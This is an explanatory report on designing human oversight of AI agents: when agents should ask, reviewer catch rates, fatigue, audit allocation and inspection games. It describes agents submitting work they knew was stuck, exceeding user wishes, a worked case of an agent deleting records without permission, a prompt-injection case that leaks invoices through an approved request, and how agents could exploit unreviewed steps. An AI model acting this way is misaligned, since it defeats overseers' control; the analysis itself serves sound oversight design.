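Scores fall so steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it will resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it will resolve all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to Opus 4.6's result on databases. In 45% of the Opus 4.6 failures that the researchers attributed to alignment, the model's reasoning showed that it knew it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway.

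Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3%, while GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%. Changes in the test may account for part of the rise, since Opus 4.6 scored 38.3%, up from an average of roughly 24% in April. They can't account for most of it, because GPT-5.4's score hardly changed.

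Instructions and training both helped the earlier models. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed guidance on when to ask. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, and much of the gain came from telling it that it must ask or fail. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, went only from 3% to 15%, and improved most when the guidance forbade it to infer answers from existing code. *HiL-Bench* also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

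HiL-Bench rates questioning with a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 combines precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves. It doesn't account for the cost of questions or failures. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve five gaps has a precision of 10%, a recall of 100% and an Ask-F1 of 18%. If questions cost $2 each and a failed task costs $1,000, spending $100 on those questions is worthwhile. If failure costs $20, the agent should have asked far fewer. A designer should therefore measure these costs directly and use Ask-F1 mainly to find out what kind of mistake an agent makes.

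### Recognizing when to act and being ready to act

An agent that asks too seldom may be unable to tell which steps are doubtful, or it may be able to tell but be too willing to go ahead. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these separately. If H is the share of justified actions that the agent takes and FA is the share of unjustified ones that it takes, then

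sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A positive criterion means that the agent is reluctant to act.

Suppose agent A takes 90% of justified actions and 50% of unjustified ones, while agent B takes 50% and 10%. If both kinds are equally common, each agent makes the right choice 70% of the time, and each has a sensitivity of 1.28. But A's criterion is −0.64 and B's is +0.64, so A acts more readily. A should ask a person more often if mistakes could do serious harm, while B may already ask too often.

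*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity and criterion in 44 open models. The researchers wrote 1,880 questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Within a family of models, larger ones usually had higher sensitivity. Size did not determine the criterion. For example, two versions of one 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could measure well, 18 were reluctant to act. In some, this came from a preference for the word "no". When the researchers reworded the questions so that "no" meant acting, four of the 16 models they tested turned out to be close to neutral.

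Adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, as did training the model to imitate itself with that pattern added. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion. The study tested whether models would act and did not give them anyone to ask. Its results still suggest that a threshold outside the model, or an instruction to ask more, can correct an agent that is too willing to act. They also suggest that an agent that can't tell doubtful steps from safe ones, as with GPT-4o-mini's constant 100% confidence, needs better information or further training.

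### Asking for information and asking for permission

These experiments all concern missing knowledge, but some steps also need a person's authority, even when the agent is certain that the step is right. Suppose only the finance manager may delete billing records, and the agent knows that two of them are duplicates. Under the basic threshold, the agent would go ahead without asking because the chance of error is zero, but the company's rules require it to ask.

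Questions of fact and questions of permission also differ in who can settle them. A file, a colleague or a stronger model can supply a fact, and an agent that finds the fact can withdraw its question. Only the finance manager, or someone acting for the manager, can give permission. The agent may find a standing permission in the company's records, but being confident about what the manager would answer doesn't give it permission. If nobody replies, the agent can sometimes reasonably guess a missing fact, but it has to leave the step undone if it lacks permission.

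One argument is that expected cost can't replace authority at all. A manager's right to decide includes the right to refuse a good proposal, so an agent doesn't have approval just because it correctly predicts that the manager would give it. Someone also has to answer for the decision, and a manager who never made it can't fairly do so. Limits on an agent exist partly to protect against errors in its estimates, and they can't do that if the agent may cross them whenever those estimates favour doing so.

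The reply is that a breach of authority is one more bad outcome, and a designer can put a price on it. If acting without permission costs B, the agent should ask when

e × L + B > A

With B at $500 and a question at $2, the agent asks the finance manager even though e is zero. Companies make similar trade-offs when they let staff approve small refunds alone, because signing off on each one would cost more than the occasional bad refund. An infinite price would also be unworkable, because even a 0.01% doubt about who owned a record would make the expected cost of touching it infinite, and the agent could hardly do anything without asking.

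If the price B of crossing a limit is finite, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Suppose B is $500, the manager is on a flight, and the agent estimates that waiting will cost $600 in duplicate invoices. The agent therefore deletes the records. The manager might be grateful, or might have had a reason to keep them that the agent didn't know. If waiting would actually have cost only $60, crossing the limit was unjustified even by the agent's own standard.

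Putting a number on the harm from interruptions and unauthorized steps is therefore more useful for setting the agent's limits than for deciding when to break them. The company can weigh the two harms against each other, then decide which steps the agent may take alone, up to what amount, and what it may do in an emergency. The agent can use the act-or-ask threshold within those limits, but it must ask before going beyond them, however sure it is. People can also use their authority to reduce the number of questions. Dong and colleagues argue that users should be able to decline a clarifying question or tell the agent to proceed without an answer. A finance manager who tires of approving the deletion of obvious duplicates can give the agent standing permission to delete them, and can later withdraw it.

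## Sharing limited human review among many actions

Human reviewers miss mistakes, but the threshold for asking a person was set as if they were always right. An agent can also propose far more steps than reviewers have time to read.

### What an imperfect review is worth

Suppose a step has a probability e of being wrong, and a wrong step costs L. A reviewer with a catch rate of c saves, on average,

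e × c × L

per review, before the cost of the reviewer's time. If a step has a 1% chance of losing $1,000, a $2 review pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of wrong steps.

| Catch rate | Saving per review | Saving after the $2 cost | Lowest chance of error that justifies a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | $8.00 | 0.20% |
| 89% | $8.90 | $6.90 | 0.22% |
| 13.6% | $1.36 | −$0.64 | 1.47% |

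The formula assumes that the agent would take the step if nobody reviewed it. That isn't true of the 100 doubtful customer records, which the agent leaves alone by default because permanently deleting one has a 4.1% chance of being wrong, above the 1% limit for permanent deletions. If a reviewer who catches 89% of errors approves a deletion, the chance of error falls to about 0.5%, and the agent can go ahead. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the chance is still about 3.6% after approval, so the agent should leave the record alone despite the approval.

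### How often people catch a dangerous command

The 89% and the 13.6% come from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. It compared human review with auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a model checks proposed steps and blocks dangerous ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

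| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers added little as a second check, catching only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. For a step with a 1% chance of losing $1,000, auto mode at this catch rate would reduce the expected loss from $10 to $1.10. Adding a review by one of these testers would reduce it by another 6 cents.

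Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length. Fatigue or habit could explain the testers' decline, but part of it may also be that the people who clicked through prompts fastest were the ones who reached 50.

The experiment measures catch rates directly, because every tester saw a command that Anthropic knew to be dangerous. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer with a database at risk might read prompts more carefully, or might be too absorbed in the work to read them at all. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rates, which matter because a check that blocked every command would catch every dangerous one. The 13.6% catch rate is good evidence that people can click through prompts without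 reading them, but a company's own reviewers may have a different catch rate.

### What real sessions add

Anthropic also used its severity scale to compare manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

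These sessions involved people's own work, but Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so people who approve steps by hand may do different work from people who choose auto mode. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each contain serious harm. If the systems flag those six and 89 others among the manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contain serious harm. If they flag the six and 244 others among the auto-mode sessions, the rate is 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

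The experiment does not have this problem, and it also favours auto mode. Given both results, auto mode is probably safer than the way most people approve commands, though neither result compares it with slow, careful review. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. These rates don't show how many mistakes people catch. If one action in 200 is dangerous, a user could reject 3% of actions and still miss every dangerous one. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach. Still, the gap suggests that users engage more with plans than with single actions.

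Many users let commands run without reviewing them. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that automatically approved certain commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let nearly any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 partly to problems with user review.

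In 80 of those reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

### How experienced users supervise

People who turn off prompts may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

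Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This method works well when an agent is editing code that the user can restore, but interrupting is too late once the agent has sent an email. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People who dislike the tool may stop using it early, so the experienced group may have trusted it more from the start.

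In the same study, Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. This suggests that a reviewer with little time could examine most irreversible actions properly by skipping nearly everything else. But Claude judged each action on its own, so the estimate may miss harm that several actions cause together.

### Ranking steps by saving per minute

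A reviewer's time is limited, so a designer should compare steps by how much a review saves per minute:

e × c × L / m

where m is the number of minutes a review takes. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes a day and catches 80% of mistakes, and an agent proposes three kinds of step.

| | File edits | Deployments | Bulk deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of error | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
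| Loss from an error | $20 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Minutes per review | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Saving per review | $0.16 | $16 | $40 |
| Saving per minute | $0.16 | $8 | $10 |

A reviewer with one hour should start with the bulk deletions, which take 20 minutes to review and save $200, and then review the deployments, which take 40 minutes and save $320. Together these reviews save $520, or 94% of the $552 that reviewing everything would save in 260 minutes. Spreading the hour over the steps at random would save about $127. Starting with the steps most likely to be wrong would save $323, because the reviewer would spend the last 20 minutes on file edits and never reach the deletions.

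The company can also use the ranking to estimate what more reviewing time would be worth. If the reviewer had only 30 minutes, each extra minute would go to a deployment and save $8. After 60 minutes, the next minute would go to a file edit and save 16 cents, which is probably less than the reviewer is paid for that minute. The company would save more by having a second person review the deletions and deployments. If that person catches 80% of the mistakes the first reviewer missed, the second review saves $2 a minute on deletions and $1.60 on deployments.

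Steps arrive throughout the day, so the reviewer can't sort them all in the morning. The designer can set a minimum saving per minute of review, such as $1, and send the reviewer only the steps whose review would save more than that. If the queue grows too long, the designer raises the minimum. With a $1 minimum, the file edits go ahead without human review even when the reviewer has nothing else to do.

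### Matching steps to reviewers

Reviewers also differ in what they are good at. Suppose a company has ten bulk deletions and ten deployments to review, with the same risks as before, and each of its two reviewers has time for ten reviews. A database specialist catches 90% of wrong deletions and 80% of wrong deployments, while a generalist catches 30% and 70%. Giving the specialist the deletions and the generalist the deployments saves $590, while the reverse saves $310.

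Researchers call the general problem *learning to defer*, in which a program learns which cases a model should decide and which should go to a person. Most early work considered one model and one person, without limiting how many cases the person could take. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that handles several people. It learns from past cases, each judged by only one expert, to predict how likely each expert is to be right about a new case. It then searches for the assignment that gives the highest overall chance of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns what each person or model is good at while the work is under way.

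Some methods still assume a perfect reviewer. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a program to predict when a language model had misjudged a social-media post or other content, and to pass doubtful cases to a person. Their cost formula counts every model error that reaches a person as corrected. If reviewers catch only some of those errors, the formula overstates the value of human review. Their system also records why the model was unsure. If evidence is missing, a senior reviewer takes the case. If the content policy is unclear, its writers can clarify it, which could make many later reviews unnecessary.

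### When more reviews let more mistakes through

In the examples so far, the reviewer's catch rate stays at 80% all day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. The reviewer catches everything up to that point, then loses two percentage points with each further review until the catch rate reaches 20%.

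Reviewing an unimportant action can therefore do harm by tiring the reviewer before an important one. Suppose C is 25 and a reviewer has 60 deployments to review, each with a 2% chance of losing $1,000, or an expected loss of $20. Adding one file edit at the start of the queue lowers the catch rate by two percentage points for about 35 deployments. This increases the expected loss by about $14 (35 × 0.02 × $20), while reviewing the edit saves at most 20 cents.

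Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. A program scored each action's risk, sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer, and let the rest go ahead without review.

| Reviews before tiring | Best share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
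| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything let more danger through than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. But the curve is simulated and follows from the assumption that each extra review reduces the reviewer's attention. Turan did not fit the rate of decline to data from real people, and credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier work. The results show that the best review rate can be below 100%, but a company can't use them to work out its own best rate.

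The labels are uncertain too. Working alone, Turan labelled the actions, then had a language model label them in the role of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If people disagree as much, a company needs to decide what counts as dangerous before it can measure a catch rate.

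Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing such reviewers fewer prompts might keep them from getting worse later in the session, but would not make them reliable.

Data from real code reviews are consistent with declining attention but don't prove it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

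Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more, and they would have left fewer comments because there was less to correct. The median time from code submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long people spent reading.

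A company can limit the risk from reviewer fatigue without knowing exactly how quickly reviewers tire. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk. If agents propose more actions than reviewers can check within those limits, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The report also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

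### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can read an approval request carefully and still miss a mistake if the request leaves out the important fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

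Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but stated the combined effect of the agent's actions and linked it to the evidence.

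| Prompt | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect did about eight percentage points better than showing the log, but with only 20 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. Even volunteers who saw the plainest prompt had a much higher catch rate than Anthropic's testers. The volunteers' whole task was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe, so they had more reason to look for problems than someone who sees one dangerous command in a long session.

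The best prompt also depends on how much there is to review. At the median times, a reviewer can read about 221 short descriptions or 108 statements of the combined effect in an hour. If there were more steps than that and all were equally risky, the short descriptions would catch about a fifth more bad steps per hour, as long as the reviewer didn't tire. But if most of the risk is in a few deployments and deletions, the reviewer has time to read a statement of the combined effect for each and will catch more mistakes.

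### Steps, plans, automated checks and finished work

A company can also change the point at which a person gets involved.

| Arrangement | What the person reviews | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Every action before it happens | Too many prompts, each with little context |
| Approval of a plan | The intended approach, before work starts | The details may be wrong, or the agent may depart from the plan |
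| Automated first review | Only what a check passes on | The person never sees what the check misses |
| After-the-fact review | The finished work | Some harm is already permanent |

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which Claude Code presents its whole plan and the user can edit it before approving it. This suits how people already divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Reviewing a plan can catch a wrong goal, such as deleting duplicate customer records that the company wanted to merge, but not an error that depends on records the agent hasn't read yet, such as treating a customer's son's record as a duplicate.

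**Automated first review.** Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read information and edit files in the user's project without a check by a model. A fast model checks all other actions and is set to block any that are doubtful. If it blocks an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, but it also let through a larger share of dangerous actions. Together, the two checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

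Suppose a check with these rates examines 1,000 permanent deletions, five of which are wrong. It blocks about four of the wrong deletions and about four of the correct ones. A reviewer who sees only the blocked deletions has about eight to examine instead of 1,000.

But letting the reviewer overrule the check could do more harm than good. If the reviewer approves all the good deletions and 20% of the bad ones, sending a blocked deletion for review gains an average of about $5 from good deletions and loses about $102 from bad ones. Review would be worthwhile only if the reviewer caught more than 99% of the bad deletions. If deletions are permanent, it is better to leave all eight rows alone. If someone could restore a wrongly deleted row for $20, review by the same person would gain about $5 and lose about $2 per blocked deletion, so it would be worthwhile if it cost less than $3.

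When an action is blocked in auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This saves the person's time, but they may hear about a problem only after the agent has tried several ways around it.

**After-the-fact review.** Finding a mistake after the action saves L − R, where R is the cost of undoing it. For a wrongly deleted row in the 30-day holding table, that is $1,000 − $20 = $980, provided nobody else would have noticed in time. For an email that a customer has already read, review may save little. The agent doesn't have to wait for the review, and the reviewer can work through a sample at a quiet time.

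*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may also have effects that never appear in the code it produces. For example, an agent could upload a password to a public website while fixing a bug, and someone who read only the corrected code would find nothing wrong. People who review finished work therefore need a record of the agent's actions as well as the result.

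These arrangements work best together. For the customer records, a person could approve the plan, a check could run on each deletion, and a reviewer could sample the holding table every week. Sending the emails can't be undone, so a person should read the template and the recipient list before the agent sends any.

### When several agents share the work

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in a team can check less than an agent working alone. The researchers asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

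In some runs, one agent did the whole task. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

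Another model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents, even though a test by any of the nine agents counted. In a statistical analysis across all five models, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it.

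Something else could have made a team both test less and build a worse program, so the analysis does not prove the cause. On a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap clearly only for Opus 4.7. All the models were from Anthropic.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to consider the whole system's safety. Making one agent responsible for overall safety, with the power to change any file, usually helped. The most reliable method combined this with a written safety specification for the whole team. This evidence comes from AI agents, but a company can apply the same idea to human reviewers by making one person responsible for examining the combined result. Otherwise, each reviewer may approve a part and assume someone else has checked the whole.

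### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could be covered, but one that only removes duplicate customer records probably would not be.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

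Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every step, and it sets no minimum catch rate. A company can therefore concentrate human review on the riskiest steps, as long as oversight remains effective. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for dealing with this bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them.

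The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. *Article 14* now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, it applies from 2 August 2028.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If their errors are independent, two people who each catch 80% of false matches together catch 96%, while two who each catch only 13.6% together catch about 25%. Confirming matches separately also makes it harder for either person to leave the checking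 to the other.

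## Keeping the rule from being gamed

The reviewer in the earlier example has one hour a day and spends it reading the bulk deletions and deployments, while all 200 file edits go ahead unread. That is the best use of the hour if mistakes happen by chance, because reviewing a file edit saves only 16 cents on average. But the calculation assumes that 1% of file edits are wrong whether or not anyone reads them. If someone who gains from avoiding scrutiny learns that nobody reads file edits, they may start making harmful changes through them.

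The agent itself could game the rule, and so could a user who doesn't want to wait for approval or an outsider who wants the agent to do something its owner would refuse. In each case the chance of a bad step depends partly on the rule, so the designer can't estimate that chance first and then choose the rule.

### A small inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as "inspection games". In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis trace it to Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler's work on checking whether countries keep arms-control agreements. They describe it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Later uses include auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

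Suppose a company can pay $2 to *audit* a step, meaning that a person reviews a step picked at random. A *violation* is a step that breaks the company's rules and benefits whoever takes it. An undetected violation costs the company $1,000. For now, assume an audit always catches a violation in time to prevent the damage. The agent, which could be a program or a person, gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 if an audit catches it.

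| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Company −$2, agent 0 | Company −$2, agent −9 |
| Company doesn't audit | Company $0, agent 0 | Company −$1,000, agent +1 |

If the company never audits, the agent does best by always violating the rule. The company should then audit every step, but the agent would then comply, and the audits would be a waste of money. In an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides must therefore act at random.

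Let p be the share of steps the company audits. A violation earns the agent, on average,

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

Complying earns 0, so the agent is indifferent between complying and violating when p is 10%. If a share q of steps are violations, skipping an audit costs the company $1,000 × q on average. An audit costs $2, so the company is indifferent between auditing and skipping when q is 0.2%.

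In equilibrium, the company audits 10% of steps, and 0.2% of steps are violations. Over 1,000 steps, 100 audits cost $200. The agent commits two violations, and the audits miss an average of 1.8 of them, which do $1,800 of damage. The total cost is $2,000, the same as auditing every step.

The 0.2% violation rate is also the threshold above which a $2 question about a permanent deletion was worth asking. If the company reviews steps only when review pays for itself, the agent can keep its violation rate at the point where review barely does. Harsher penalties don't lower that rate. If the agent loses 99 instead of 9 when an audit catches it, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 1%, but the violation rate stays at 0.2% because it depends only on the company's costs.

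### Announcing the audit rate

The company does much better if it can announce an audit rate and keep to it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, studied an inspector who can announce a random strategy in advance. The other player can't openly threaten to break the rules because it has already promised to comply.

If the company announces that it will audit 11% of steps, and the agent believes it, the agent complies, because a violation is worth 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 on average. The company pays $220 for 110 audits per 1,000 steps, instead of $2,000 to audit every step.

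The company needs to set the audit rate somewhat above 10% because it doesn't know the agent's gain exactly. If an undetected violation is worth 1.2 to the agent, the audit rate has to exceed 11.8%, so an announced rate of 11% would not deter the agent. A rate of 15% would deter any gain up to about 1.6 and would cost only 30 cents a step.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Committing is harder than announcing, because once the agent complies, audits stop finding violations, and a manager may see $220 spent for no result and cut the budget. If the agent notices the cut, it again has an incentive to break the rule.

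A company can make its promise to audit unreviewed steps more credible by having a program pick the steps, setting the audit budget in advance, and giving control of the budget to someone who doesn't benefit from cutting it. It can also publish how many audits it does. The audits also measure how often unreviewed steps go wrong, so the company has a reason to continue them even when no errors turn up.

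### Why a fixed quota is weaker

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, models an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. The other side sees each inspection and can count how many are left.

If a company audits each step of a ten-step task independently with a probability of 11%, it carries out 1.1 audits per task on average, and the agent can never expect to gain from a violation. If the company always audits exactly one step, the agent can wait for the audit and then commit a violation without being caught. By von Stengel's formula, an agent that plans one violation can then expect to gain 0.47, even if the company times the audit as well as possible. The expected gain falls to 0.17 with a quota of two audits and 0.04 with a quota of three, so even three audits from a quota deter violations less than independent audits that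 average 1.1 per task.

Drawing audits independently makes the workload uneven. About 1 in 50 ten-step tasks would require four or more audits, so reviewers need some spare time.

Another of von Stengel's results helps a company that can't tell which violations it has missed. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it, the inspector's best timing doesn't depend on how many violations the other side plans or has already got away with.

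### Audits that miss violations

If an audit catches only a fraction c of violations, a violation is worth 1 − 10pc to the agent, where p is the share of steps audited, so the company has to audit more than 10% / c of steps. Anthropic measured an 89% catch rate for its automated check, which would require auditing 11.2% of steps. Its human testers caught 13.6%, which would require auditing 74% of steps, at a cost of $1.47 a step. If the catch rate is below 10%, even auditing every step would not deter violations.

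A slower audit can therefore be cheaper overall. If each audit cost $5 and caught 90% of violations, only 11.1% of steps would need one, for an average of about 56 cents across all steps.

Random audits also take time from other reviews. Auditing 11% of the 200 file edits would take 22 minutes a day. If those minutes came out of the reviewer's hour, 11 deployments would go unreviewed, and the mistakes those reviews would have prevented would cost the company about $172 a day. The company would usually do better to pay for an extra 22 minutes of review.

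### Removing the gain from a false report

An allocation rule often relies on what the agent or user reports, such as whether a deletion is recoverable. Economists have studied similar problems with borrowers and taxpayers. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a case where only the owner of some income knows its size, unless someone pays to verify it.

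Suppose a borrower's project yields either $50 or $200, and the lender can find out which for $5. If the borrower owes half of whatever income they report and the lender never verifies it, the borrower will always report $50 and pay $25. Now suppose the borrower owes a fixed $110, and if they report less than that, the lender verifies the income and takes all of it. A borrower with $200 keeps $90 by telling the truth and nothing by claiming to have $50. This resembles ordinary debt, in which the lender investigates only when the borrower doesn't pay. Every report that avoids verification must require the same payment, because otherwise borrowers would choose the report with the lowest one.

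Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that auditing low reports at random can cost less than verifying all of them, and that the best scheme may reward people whose reports turn out to be true. In the loan example, a borrower who falsely claims to have $50 keeps $150 if the lender doesn't verify the report and nothing if it does. Telling the truth earns $90, so lying doesn't pay if the lender verifies more than 40% of low reports. This cuts the average verification cost from $5 to about $2 per low report. The lender again has to commit to verifying, because if borrowers are honest, every low report is true and verifying it looks pointless.

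An agent's allocation rule should therefore ensure that nobody gains by making the report that avoids review. Suppose deletions reported as permanent wait for a person, while deletions reported as recoverable go ahead at once. Anyone in a hurry will report "recoverable". The company can remove this incentive by sending every deletion reported as recoverable through the 30-day holding table. Truthful users lose nothing, and a false report no longer leads to a permanent deletion.

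### What counts as a penalty for an AI system

The inspection game assumes that the agent knows the audit rate, believes it, and has something to lose. If G is the agent's gain from an undetected violation and F is its loss when an audit catches one, the company has to audit more than G / (G + F) of steps to deter violations. The table uses G = 1.

| Agent's loss if an audit catches it | Audit rate needed | Cost per step |
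|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $2.00 |
| 1 | 50% | $1.00 |
| 9 | 10% | $0.20 |
| 99 | 1% | $0.02 |

A person can lose pay, a job or a contract for breaking a rule. A company can't fine a software agent, and blocking a violation only takes away the gain. The agent therefore loses nothing by trying, which puts it in the first row.

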